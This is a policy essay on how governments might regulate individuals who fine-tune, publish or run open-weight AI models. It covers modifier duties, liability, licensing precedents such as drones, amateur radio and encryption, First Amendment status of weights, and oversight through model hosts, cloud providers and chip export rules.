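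California's other change came in AB 1856, which is about operating systems rather than AI. A 2025 law required operating system providers to ask for each user's age and pass an age range to apps. Slater (2026) explains in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that this suited Apple and Microsoft but not the volunteers who maintain versions of Linux, some of which have no central user accounts. AB 1856 exempts anyone who distributes the software under terms that let people copy, redistribute and modify it. The Senate passed it 39–0 and the Assembly 69–0 (CyberInsider, 2026), and Newsom signed it (Mondaq, *California's 2026 Legislative Session Wraps*, 2026).

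An exemption based on the licence is much easier for a hobbyist to understand than SB 1000's feasibility clause. But copying it into a law on dangerous models would be risky, because a company worth billions could escape the law by choosing the right licence. Slater also opposes a blanket exemption for open source, and argues that duties should match what a person knows and controls.

### Liability after harm

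Criminal law applies as usual to a person who uses a model to commit a crime, but it is less clear when it applies to the person who published the model. American federal law prohibits distributing instructions for a weapon of mass destruction if the distributor intends them to be used in a violent crime or knows that the recipient plans to use them that way. Someone who uploads a model for strangers usually knows nothing about any particular recipient. Britain's Computer Misuse Act is broader, because it covers anyone who supplies a program or data "believing that it is likely to be used" for hacking. A publisher who advertises a model as a tool for breaking into networks would face a real risk of prosecution, while someone who shares a general coding model probably would not.

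Legislators can also ban a narrow kind of model. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed making it a crime to possess or supply an AI model optimised for creating child sexual abuse images. Such an offence depends on the model's purpose, so it needs no compute threshold and can apply to a person at home who has not yet used the model.

Product liability mainly affects the seller. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which should protect the publisher. The seller can be liable even for a defect that was already in the free model. American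 product liability law also generally applies to people in the business of supplying products, and American courts are still working out when software counts as a product.

Negligence law can apply to all three people, because it requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property. Williams and colleagues suggest that a modifier's mistakes may be easier to foresee than the original developer's. Someone who fine-tunes a model to recommend drug doses, for example, knows what could go wrong. But the victim has to prove that the modifier was careless and that this caused the harm, usually without knowing how the model was made. If a criminal used the model, or someone else changed it again, the publisher can blame that person instead.

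Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes two state laws that expand civil remedies for people whose voice or image is copied without their consent.

Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce". This may be because modified models have done little serious harm so far. But harm is also hard to trace to a modification, which makes lawsuits hard to win and would keep such cases out of the record.

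### Whether to regulate modifiers directly

Williams and colleagues think legislators will probably need to do more than wait for courts to develop the law. Their article on the EU and UK compares three approaches.

Legislators could put duties directly on people who modify models. A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification itself, and well-meaning modifiers would know what to do. The drawback is the number of people these duties would cover. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models of all kinds at one point, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows fine-tuning, grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. Compliance would be hardest for the smallest developers, some of whom might give up or ignore the law. People who weaken safeguards by accident would often not know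 there was a risk to deal with.

Rules could also make the original developer responsible for anticipating modifications. A company could check who its fine-tuning customers are, restrict what they do, and leave a safety margin in case someone improves the model. Many companies already do some of this, but many of these measures are impractical once the weights are public. Making developers responsible could also encourage them to store customers' conversations or forbid modification altogether, which would give the largest developers even more control.

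The lightest approach is to add no new duties, clarify how negligence law applies and publish voluntary guidance. This costs little and lets governments try out a requirement before making it compulsory. But people who mean harm would ignore the guidance, and negligence law develops slowly.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance and with duties on original developers, while governments track whether modified models cause harm. If modified models do cause harm, a small group of modifiers should get duties of their own. These duties would apply only if the original model is already regulated, and only to people who knowingly make a significant change to its safeguards or have other reasons to think their modification could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on dangerous tasks, and the use of a lot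 of compute. These modifiers would have to register with an authority and show that the risk is acceptable or that they have contained it.

This duty to register fits the danger far better than the one-third rule. It would cover a person who deliberately strips a regulated model's safeguards in an afternoon, and it would normally leave out someone who spends weeks teaching the same model Welsh. It has two weaknesses. Honest people are the most likely to register, although the duty would at least give a regulator grounds to act against the others. It would also miss a modifier who makes an unregulated small model dangerous, a possibility Williams and colleagues acknowledge.

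### Matching responsibility to control

Slater's principle is useful for dividing duties among the three people. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, develops the principle for open-weight models, where several people each have some control. The essay compares this to road safety, where carmakers must meet safety standards, drivers need a licence, and a bar can be liable for serving someone who is visibly drunk.

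On this view, the home user is responsible for deliberate misuse. The seller is responsible for what data and tools the service can access, which actions need a person's approval and what the system records. The publisher is responsible for the fine-tuning and the decision to upload, but not for everything strangers later do with the model.

Publishers choose to give up control, so if responsibility simply shrank along with control, they could avoid responsibility for a dangerous model by uploading it. The principle therefore works only if a publisher's main duties apply before the upload, while the publisher can still test the model or keep it private. The essay accepts that releasing a catastrophically dangerous model could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control. Even so, it would let a government block a release only if the model made catastrophic harm much easier than existing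 tools do, and if blocking it would reduce the danger rather than move it to another country. The essay reports finding no public evidence by July 2026 that any open-weight model was that dangerous.

A law could require some care before a release without blocking it, but current rules require very little. A person who removes a text model's refusals and uploads the result fully controls both steps. Under the Commission's one-third rule, that person is normally not a provider, and California's labelling law requires nothing of them because the model produces only text.

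## Registering or licensing individual developers

Legislators could require individual developers to register, or to get a licence before training or publishing certain models. The main argument for this is that one person with a widely available model might eventually be able to kill a great many people, and better oversight of companies and ministries would not prevent that.

### The vulnerable-world argument

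The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a general version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or shades of grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His main example is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but he imagines that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A ban on nuclear physics would fail because someone would leak or rediscover the method, and no government could collect all the glass. People would destroy cities until states watched everyone closely enough to stop them, or until society had collapsed so far that nobody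 could build a bomb.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. The world is vulnerable because police cannot reliably stop people before they act, no global body can reliably make states cooperate, and people have very different motives. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

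Applied to open-weight models, the argument runs as follows:

1. Someone publishes a model that lets an ordinary person cause mass death.
2. Among the many people who can run it, at least a few want to do so.
3. The threat of punishment does not deter them.
4. Oversight of companies and public bodies does not stop them, because they need no organisation.
5. So preventing the harm requires some check on individuals before they act.

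Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would try to cause a catastrophe and could not be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Halving that number would lower the risk by only about 8%, assuming that a catastrophe takes somewhere between one and 10,000 such people and that each tenfold step in that range is equally likely. Halving covers about 0.3 of a tenfold step (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3), and the range has four. Bostrom's own figure is 5% or 10%.

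### The surveillance it would require

Bostrom thinks that, in general, only extremely effective preventive policing could deal with a threat like this. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, which is less than 1% of global economic output.

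Such a system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to react. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that even an unused system could make oppression more likely, and that full surveillance could help despots crush rebellions and could make people afraid to say anything unusual. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

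A register of AI developers would be far milder than this, but Bostrom's argument gives it little support, because the undeterrable person in step 3 would not register. The argument better supports measures that work without a dangerous person's cooperation, such as making the materials for a weapon hard to get. For biology, Bostrom suggests background checks in some laboratories, licences for amateur biohacking, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of selling DNA synthesis machines to anyone.

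He also notes that a new technology may at first need rare skills or equipment. Screening the few people who can use it could gain several years. AI may be similar if only a few people can turn an ordinary open-weight model into a very dangerous one. But once one of them publishes the result, everyone else can skip the difficult part. It therefore makes more sense to aim a rule at people who publish dangerous models than at everyone who runs one.

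### Objections to the argument

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), who responded before the final paper appeared, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable to scenarios like easy nukes. He also warned of the downsides of relying too heavily on governance to handle extreme cases.

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023) objects to the surveillance that enforcing licensing would involve. He quotes Yo Shavit, who concedes in a paper on monitoring AI chips that full enforcement "would require surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers", which Shavit considered ethically unacceptable. Howard thinks licensing could not work without this surveillance, because people could pool their gaming computers over the internet to train a large model. He would rather regulate how people use AI and secure sensitive equipment, such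 as machines that print DNA.

The pooling example is weaker than it looks, because a project that recruited enough gamers would be hard to hide. Howard's point applies better to fine-tuning, which one person can do at home in a day. He also argues that most people would use powerful models to create and protect, but Bostrom's argument holds even if only a few would not. Howard prefers punishing harmful use, but this works badly for harms that no punishment or compensation can repair.

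A third objection concerns evidence. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should restrict open models only when there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. It judged in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That judgement now looks outdated for hacking, since Epoch AI's researchers have used an open-weight model to build working browser attacks for about $1,000 each. But a browser attack is far less serious than the death of 15% of humanity. The present evidence may justify a light duty on a few people, but not monitoring everyone.

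### Four tests of a reasonable rule

A rule for individuals should pass four tests:

- **Detection:** can officials find out that the activity is happening?
- **Burden:** is the cost to honest people proportionate to the harm the rule might prevent?
- **Effect:** does the rule lower the risk?
- **Intrusion:** how much of private life must the state see to enforce it?

These tests often conflict. Officials could detect almost anything on a home computer if the law let them search it at any time, but few people would accept that. The table applies the tests to four possible rules for individuals.

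| Rule | Detection | Burden | Effect | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Easy for people who publish openly | Light, if the form is short | Small, mainly better information | Names and details of models |
| Licence to train | Poor for fine-tuning at home | Heavy, since it could cover students | Small for individuals | Activity on private computers |
| Licence to publish | Good for public uploads, poor for private sharing | Depends on how many models it covers | Potentially large, because it applies before release | The model and its publisher |
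| Report dangerous findings | Poor, unless someone else finds out | Light | Moderate, as an early warning | Only what the person reports |

#### Registration

The most developed proposal for an AI register covers models rather than people. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a scheme that Hadfield first proposed in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. To deploy a frontier model in a country, a developer would have to tell the government how much compute and data went into the model, where the data came from, how many parameters the model has, and what tests the developer has run and dangers it knows of. The model would not have to meet any standard, and the government would keep the information confidential.

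Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new employee may legally work. This would spread enforcement across thousands of businesses and give foreign developers a reason to comply. If a serious danger came to light, the government could suspend the model's registration, and buyers would have to stop using it.

Hadfield's registration scheme would leave out hobbyists. Its suggested starting threshold was just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, because she wanted to give governments information they did not yet have. Extending the scheme to individuals would make it much weaker. A hobbyist who gives a model away has no buyers to check the register, and suspending the registration would not delete anyone's copy. The register would also fill up with harmless variants unless it covered only a few kinds of modification. Williams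 and colleagues avoid that problem by proposing a narrower duty for people who knowingly weaken a regulated model's safeguards.

#### A licence to train

Of the four rules, a licence to train is the least suitable for individuals. If it covered only very large training runs, almost no individual would need one. If it covered fine-tuning, a student who adapted a small model for a class might have to apply, while someone with bad intentions could do the same work at home unnoticed. Officials could catch that person only by monitoring private computers, which both Shavit and Howard reject.

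#### A licence to publish

Officials can read the description of a publicly uploaded model and test it without looking inside anyone's home. NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, lists several ways to restrict the release of model weights, including outright bans, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, and staged release, in which the developer gives more people access as it learns about the risks.

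Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so a licence has to come before the upload. But requiring one for every upload would be absurd, because most uploads are small variants of other models. The law would need to require a licence only in narrow cases, such as removing the safeguards of a model that a government has already found dangerous. Some people would still upload anonymously, use a foreign site or share files privately.

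AI Frontiers describes broader bipartisan proposals in Congress that would license only low-risk frontier models for open release and make it a crime to upload or even download other frontier models. Punishing people for downloading a model would be intrusive, because the police would have to find out what people keep on their own machines. It would also turn a great many curious people into criminals.

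#### A duty to report dangerous findings

Someone testing a modified model might discover that it gives expert help with a biological weapon. A reporting duty would require them to tell a government body privately instead of posting the discovery online. Bostrom's story of the physicist Leo Szilard shows why a private channel is useful. Szilard wanted colleagues to stop publishing work that could lead to an atomic bomb, but to persuade them he had to explain the danger, which spread the idea further.

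Officials would rarely know that someone had failed to report, so this duty would depend mostly on people's honesty. It could also discourage testing, since a person who never looks for a danger has nothing to report. Legislators could reduce this problem by promising not to prosecute people for creating a model that they promptly reported. AI Frontiers would accept a stronger version for frontier developers, with an outside evaluation before release and the results shared with bodies such as CAISI or AISI, but few hobbyists could pay for such an evaluation.

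### Recreational drones

Governments have regulated amateurs before, and drone registration is a recent example. In December 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began requiring hobbyists who flew drones weighing more than 250 grams to register. They paid $5, received a number and marked it on the aircraft.

The FAA took the 250-gram limit from a task force that estimated how hard a falling drone would hit someone. A falling object's energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. For a 250-gram drone falling at 25 metres a second, this gives:

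½ × 0.25 × 25² ≈ 78 joules

The task force judged that a blow to the head of about 80 joules had roughly a 30% chance of killing someone. Since a drone was also unlikely to hit anyone, the task force concluded that drones under the weight limit were safe enough to exempt, using weight as a rough measure of danger that anyone could check on a kitchen scale.

John Taylor, a drone hobbyist, challenged the rule. In *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington struck it down for model aircraft, because under a 2012 law the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". The court did not find that registering hobbyists violated their rights. Congress restored registration that December, and in 2018 it also required recreational flyers to pass a safety test. Most registered drones must now broadcast an identification signal.

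Drone registration was enforceable because drones are physical objects that people buy in shops and fly where others can see them. Model weights on a private disk have none of these features. Weights on a public site are somewhat more like drones, since the site can display a registration number next to them, but anyone who copies the file can leave the number out. A large model can also be harmless and a small one dangerous, so neither file size nor compute measures danger as well as a kitchen scale does for a falling drone.

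Legislators can also learn from *Taylor* that an agency needs clear authority before it regulates hobbyists. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to require a new act of Congress before an agency could license AI models.

### Amateur radio

Amateur radio operators face a stricter rule, because they need a licence before they transmit. In the United States, an applicant for the basic licence must answer at least 26 of 35 questions correctly on rules, safety and radio technology. Volunteers run the exams, the licence lasts ten years, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges $35. Hundreds of thousands of Americans have one, so a hobby can stay popular even when it requires a licence.

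Anyone with a receiver can detect a transmission, and investigators can trace its source. Amateur radio operators must give their call sign at least every ten minutes and generally may not send messages in codes meant to hide their meaning. Other amateurs help enforce the rules because an illegal signal can interfere with their own. Listening, which is more private than transmitting, generally requires no licence.

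Running a model sends out no such signal, and one person's use doesn't interfere with another's. Publishing a model is more like transmitting, because strangers can see it and may complain. A short exam for people who publish modified models could teach them how to avoid weakening safeguards by accident, but it would do nothing about people who weaken them on purpose. The legal justification for radio licences doesn't apply to models either. Courts accept these licences largely because the radio spectrum is limited, whereas copying weights uses up nothing scarce.

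### Published encryption code

Encryption is the closest precedent, because the US government tried to control information that individuals wanted to publish. In the early 1990s it classified strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley doctoral student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. According to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*, the rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence first.

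Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the State Department refused Bernstein permission for both his encryption program and the academic paper that described it. A district court ruled for Bernstein in 1996. That November, President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a Commerce Department list with far fewer restrictions.

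In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein, two to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. But the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never reheard it, so the ruling has no legal force. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states, held that the First Amendment protects source code.

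Meanwhile the government replaced licensing with a much lighter notification requirement. From January 2000, people could publish encryption source code online without a licence if they emailed officials a copy or its web address. In 2021 the Commerce Department dropped the email requirement for standard forms of encryption.

This rule worked because it required very little. Publishers only had to tell officials about something they were about to make public, and a known author risked more by ignoring the rule than by sending an email. Publicly released model weights are similar, since they also have a web address and usually an account behind them. But officials could relax the encryption rules this far partly because they had given up trying to stop the code from spreading. A notice on the day of release is too late to keep a dangerous model from spreading. Officials would need notice early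 enough to test the model, and some power to delay its release if the results were alarming.

### Whether model weights are speech

American courts have not settled whether the Constitution allows the government to delay the publication of model weights. If the weights count as speech, the First Amendment limits how far the government can restrict their release.

Rozenshtein argues that model weights generally do not count as speech. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but weights are billions of numbers that determine what a machine does. Even a skilled engineer can learn little from them without running the model or analysing it with other software. Rozenshtein borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's comparison to a padlock, which isn't speech even though handing it to someone may be the best way to explain how it works.

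Mark and Scher similarly think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, which people write and discuss, but not the weights. They compare weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer translates source code into. They say the Ninth Circuit denied object code protection in *Bernstein*, but Rozenshtein's account is more accurate, since the judges explicitly left that question open. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that safety rules for weights should survive a First Amendment challenge, because courts have repeatedly upheld similar restrictions even on source code.

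There are good First Amendment arguments on the other side. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital-rights group, told NTIA that the First Amendment may require the government to tailor any restriction on open models. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that what a model writes is speech rather than conduct. If so, a ban on the weights could violate the rights of people who use the model to write or learn. Rozenshtein accepts a limited version of this point. He notes that the government could not ban a video game just because nobody reads its object code, but that most AI users use it through a company's service and don't need the weights.

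The most relevant recent case concerns a 2018 New Jersey law that made it a crime to give digital instructions for 3D-printing a firearm to anyone who is not a licensed manufacturer (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). Defense Distributed, a company that publishes such files, sued. In February 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against the company in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), with Judge Krause writing the opinion. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that code can be protected speech, but found that the company had not presented enough facts to show that its own code was expressive.

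Gun files resemble weights more than Bernstein's program does, because people mostly want gun files, like weights, for what a machine will do with them. Under this ruling, someone who publishes weights would probably have to show what idea they express, which Rozenshtein's argument suggests would be difficult. The company has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates needs any further sign of expressiveness to be protected. In the petition, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) claim that federal appeals courts now disagree on this. The court docketed the petition on 12 August but had not then agreed to hear the case, according to Josh C in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*.

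Even if publishing weights is partly expressive, the government can sometimes restrict it. FIRE's *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?* explains the test from *United States v. O'Brien*, in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card in protest. The government must have an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the restriction on speech must be no greater than that interest requires. Rozenshtein would apply much the same standard to someone who released weights as a protest against AI regulation.

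### Prior restraint and the safeguards for a licence

A prior restraint is a government measure that forbids communication in advance rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that such measures are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher take from the case the standard that the government may block publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

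In 1979, the government did persuade a judge to block a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A newspaper then published similar material, and the government dropped the case. The case suggests that a court order against one publisher may not stop a file from spreading.

Licensing schemes face a somewhat easier standard, because they set conditions for publication instead of banning it. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that a scheme needs if it restricts speech:

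- The law states clear standards for granting or refusing a licence.
- Officials decide promptly.
- The applicant can go to court.
- The government has to justify a refusal.

Courts might not require these safeguards if a rule is "content-neutral", meaning it doesn't depend on what someone is saying. In that case the government needs only an important interest and a rule that substantially serves it. But a test of whether a model explains how to make a biological weapon depends on content, so a court might demand a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. Mark and Scher think a well-written law could meet even this standard. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that those groups were about to attack the United States.

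Their conclusions are tentative. Scher's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a later version as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, with a note that the work is a starting point outside its team's expertise. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, more cautiously proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme, even though nobody knows whether weights are speech. This makes sense for individuals whatever the courts decide, because a hobbyist needs protection from arbitrary officials at least as much as a large company does.

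The safeguards would need some adjustment for people without lawyers. A right to go to court means little to a student who cannot afford to sue, so the law could automatically permit publication if officials missed a short deadline. Officials could also run the safety tests at public expense, since the government has to justify a refusal anyway. A standard such as "unreasonably dangerous" would be too vague for someone working alone, who needs to know before uploading a model whether it needs a licence.

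Registration is less restrictive than licensing, but it also raises free speech questions. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warns that laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment. A register of individuals would also take away their anonymity, and in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) the Supreme Court protected the right to hand out anonymous political leaflets. A confidential register would reduce this problem, though the government would still know who had published what.

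### Expression and privacy in Europe

European law gives governments more room to restrict publication. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary for aims such as public safety. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), the European Court of Human Rights said that the convention does not forbid prior restraints as such, but that they call for "the most careful scrutiny". Whether Article 10 covers model weights remains unsettled.

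Privacy law may be the bigger obstacle to monitoring individuals. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that made telecoms companies store records of almost everyone's communications, partly because it covered people with no connection to serious crime. A rule that required officials to monitor all home computers for dangerous models would face the same objection. A short register of people who publish certain models would be much easier to defend, because it would cover only people who had chosen to release a model to the public.

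## Reaching individuals through hosts, cloud providers and chip sellers

A register of people who publish models would work only if those people came forward. Governments can instead put duties on the companies that individuals rely on: sites that host model weights, cloud companies that rent out computing power, and firms that sell advanced chips. Financial regulation already works this way, with banks checking who their customers are and reporting suspicious payments so that the police don't have to monitor everyone's spending.

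These intermediaries suit regulators because there are few of them, they keep records and they already have to comply with other laws. Most people who publish open models use one site, Hugging Face. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses, for how long and with how much network traffic, to bill customers and detect fraud.

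How much an intermediary can see depends on what the individual is doing. Someone who runs an 8-billion-parameter model at home deals only with the host they download it from and the shop that sold them the graphics card, and neither sees anything after that. Someone who wants to run a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro will probably have to rent a server, so a cloud company at least has their name and a payment record.

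### Sites that host weights

A host receives the weights, the publisher's description of the model, an account name and sometimes complaints from users. It can leave the model up, attach a warning, limit who may download it, delete it or ban the account. In 2022 Hugging Face restricted and then disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that its maker had fine-tuned on posts from a notoriously abusive message board. Hugging Face could not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

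A host also knows little about what most of its models can do. Hugging Face has over three million, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026), and testing even one for biological or hacking abilities takes expertise and money. So hosts rely mostly on descriptions and complaints.

Few laws specifically cover what hosts must do about dangerous models. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to let people report illegal content and to process those reports, but it bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor content. A text model with its refusals removed is usually legal, so reporting it under that law would achieve little. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most civil lawsuits over what their users upload, though not from federal criminal law. Courts have not settled how it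 applies to model weights. California's labelling rule for hosts, which starts in January 2027, covers fake media rather than weapons or hacking.

That leaves the hosts' own policies. Hugging Face forbids unlawful and some other harmful content, and it lets publishers require users to share contact details before downloading a model. But it has hosted many models that their publishers advertise as "uncensored". Some of these have legitimate uses, such as fiction or safety research, and a blanket ban would remove them along with the few that pose a serious risk.

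Hosts could meet a narrower duty. A government body such as CAISI could test suspicious models and notify the host of any that exceeded a published danger threshold, and the host would have to remove them within a day or two. The host would not have to assess biological risks itself, and the publisher could appeal to a court. This would slow the spread of a dangerous model but would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

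### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, the largest model host, for about $12.9 billion. It expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Hugging Face has 18 million users, and more than 200,000 companies use it to find, test and adapt models. Nvidia promised that the site would keep supporting models from every developer, and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it.

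Those promises are about competition. The Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two unnamed people cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such questions are a normal part of a merger review and may not lead to any action.

The purchase matters for oversight because it would give one company control of two of the three places where a government might reach individuals. Nvidia could afford far more model testing than Hugging Face can, but it also earns money when people run open models, so it has a commercial reason not to remove many of them. Officials would also have unusual influence over the site, because Nvidia needs export licences from the Commerce Department. It might delete a model after a phone call from an official, and the model's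 publisher would have no law or court order to challenge.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

"Know your customer" checks come from banking, where a bank must verify who a client is before opening an account. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require similar checks from companies that rent out computing power. Their scheme has four parts: a compute threshold that officials can adjust, clear rules on what providers must record and report, enough government expertise to run the scheme with industry, and cooperation with other countries.

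The provider would count how many chip-hours each customer used and raise a warning at set fractions of the threshold. Ansari notes that it could do this without looking at the customer's data or code. With a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, the American frontier threshold of 10²⁶ operations corresponds to:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

The fine-tune of an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, comes to:

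4.8 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 3.3 chip-hours

At $2 an hour, that is about $7. Egan and Heim meant their scheme to leave out small customers like this one. A threshold low enough to include a $7 job would include nearly everyone who rents a chip. Identity records would help mainly after a crime, when police were trying to find out who had rented the server used in it.

### The American rule proposed in 2024

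The Commerce Department proposed customer checks in January 2024. As Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), a law firm, explains, the identity checks came from an order that President Trump had signed in January 2021, and providers would also have been responsible for foreign companies that resold their services. The proposal had three parts, according to National Law Review:

- Providers would verify the identity of foreign customers.
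- The Commerce Department could restrict access for particular foreigners or countries.
- Providers would report foreigners who trained large models that could help with malicious hacking.

A provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them for some information, including American hobbyists, who were not the target. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the department to assess the cost to small businesses and argued that good cybersecurity practice would stop more abuse than identity checks.

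The Commerce Department does not appear to have finished the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed but not enacted. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* gives its status as "processing consultation", dated 29 April 2024, the day the comment period closed. President Biden's 2023 order, the source of the reporting requirement for large models, has been revoked, but the identity checks came from a separate 2021 order.

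### The rule in force since November 2026

A different American rule now requires some customer checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, put it into effect on 19 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the dates). BIS (2026) says it wants to stop foreign companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting the same chips in a third country. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the checks work roughly as follows:

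1. Before shipping advanced chips to a foreign data centre, the exporter obtains records of how the data centre checks its customers, including whether companies from restricted countries own or control them.
2. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before going ahead.
3. If the data centre will give companies from restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power, the exporter needs a licence.
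4. If the data centre starts doing so later, whoever runs it needs a licence, even if someone else imported the chips.

The restricted countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, that many would take over seven months to train Kimi K2.5 and 16 seconds to do the $7 fine-tune. The rule is about Chinese companies and places no requirements on a cloud company that rents a few chips to someone in Ohio.

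The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had maintained since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but it has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. BIS nevertheless claims that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), that claim will probably surprise many of the companies involved.

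### Sellers of advanced chips

A chip seller knows the buyer, the quantity and the destination, and can ship the chips, refuse, or apply for a licence. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will pass them on. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports the parties, product, quantity and destination to BIS each month.

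A January 2026 rule lets officials consider sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. According to the Federal Register, the exporter must certify, among other things, that the recipient has adequate security procedures and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips. The law firm Pillsbury says the buyer's customer checks must also be able to stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

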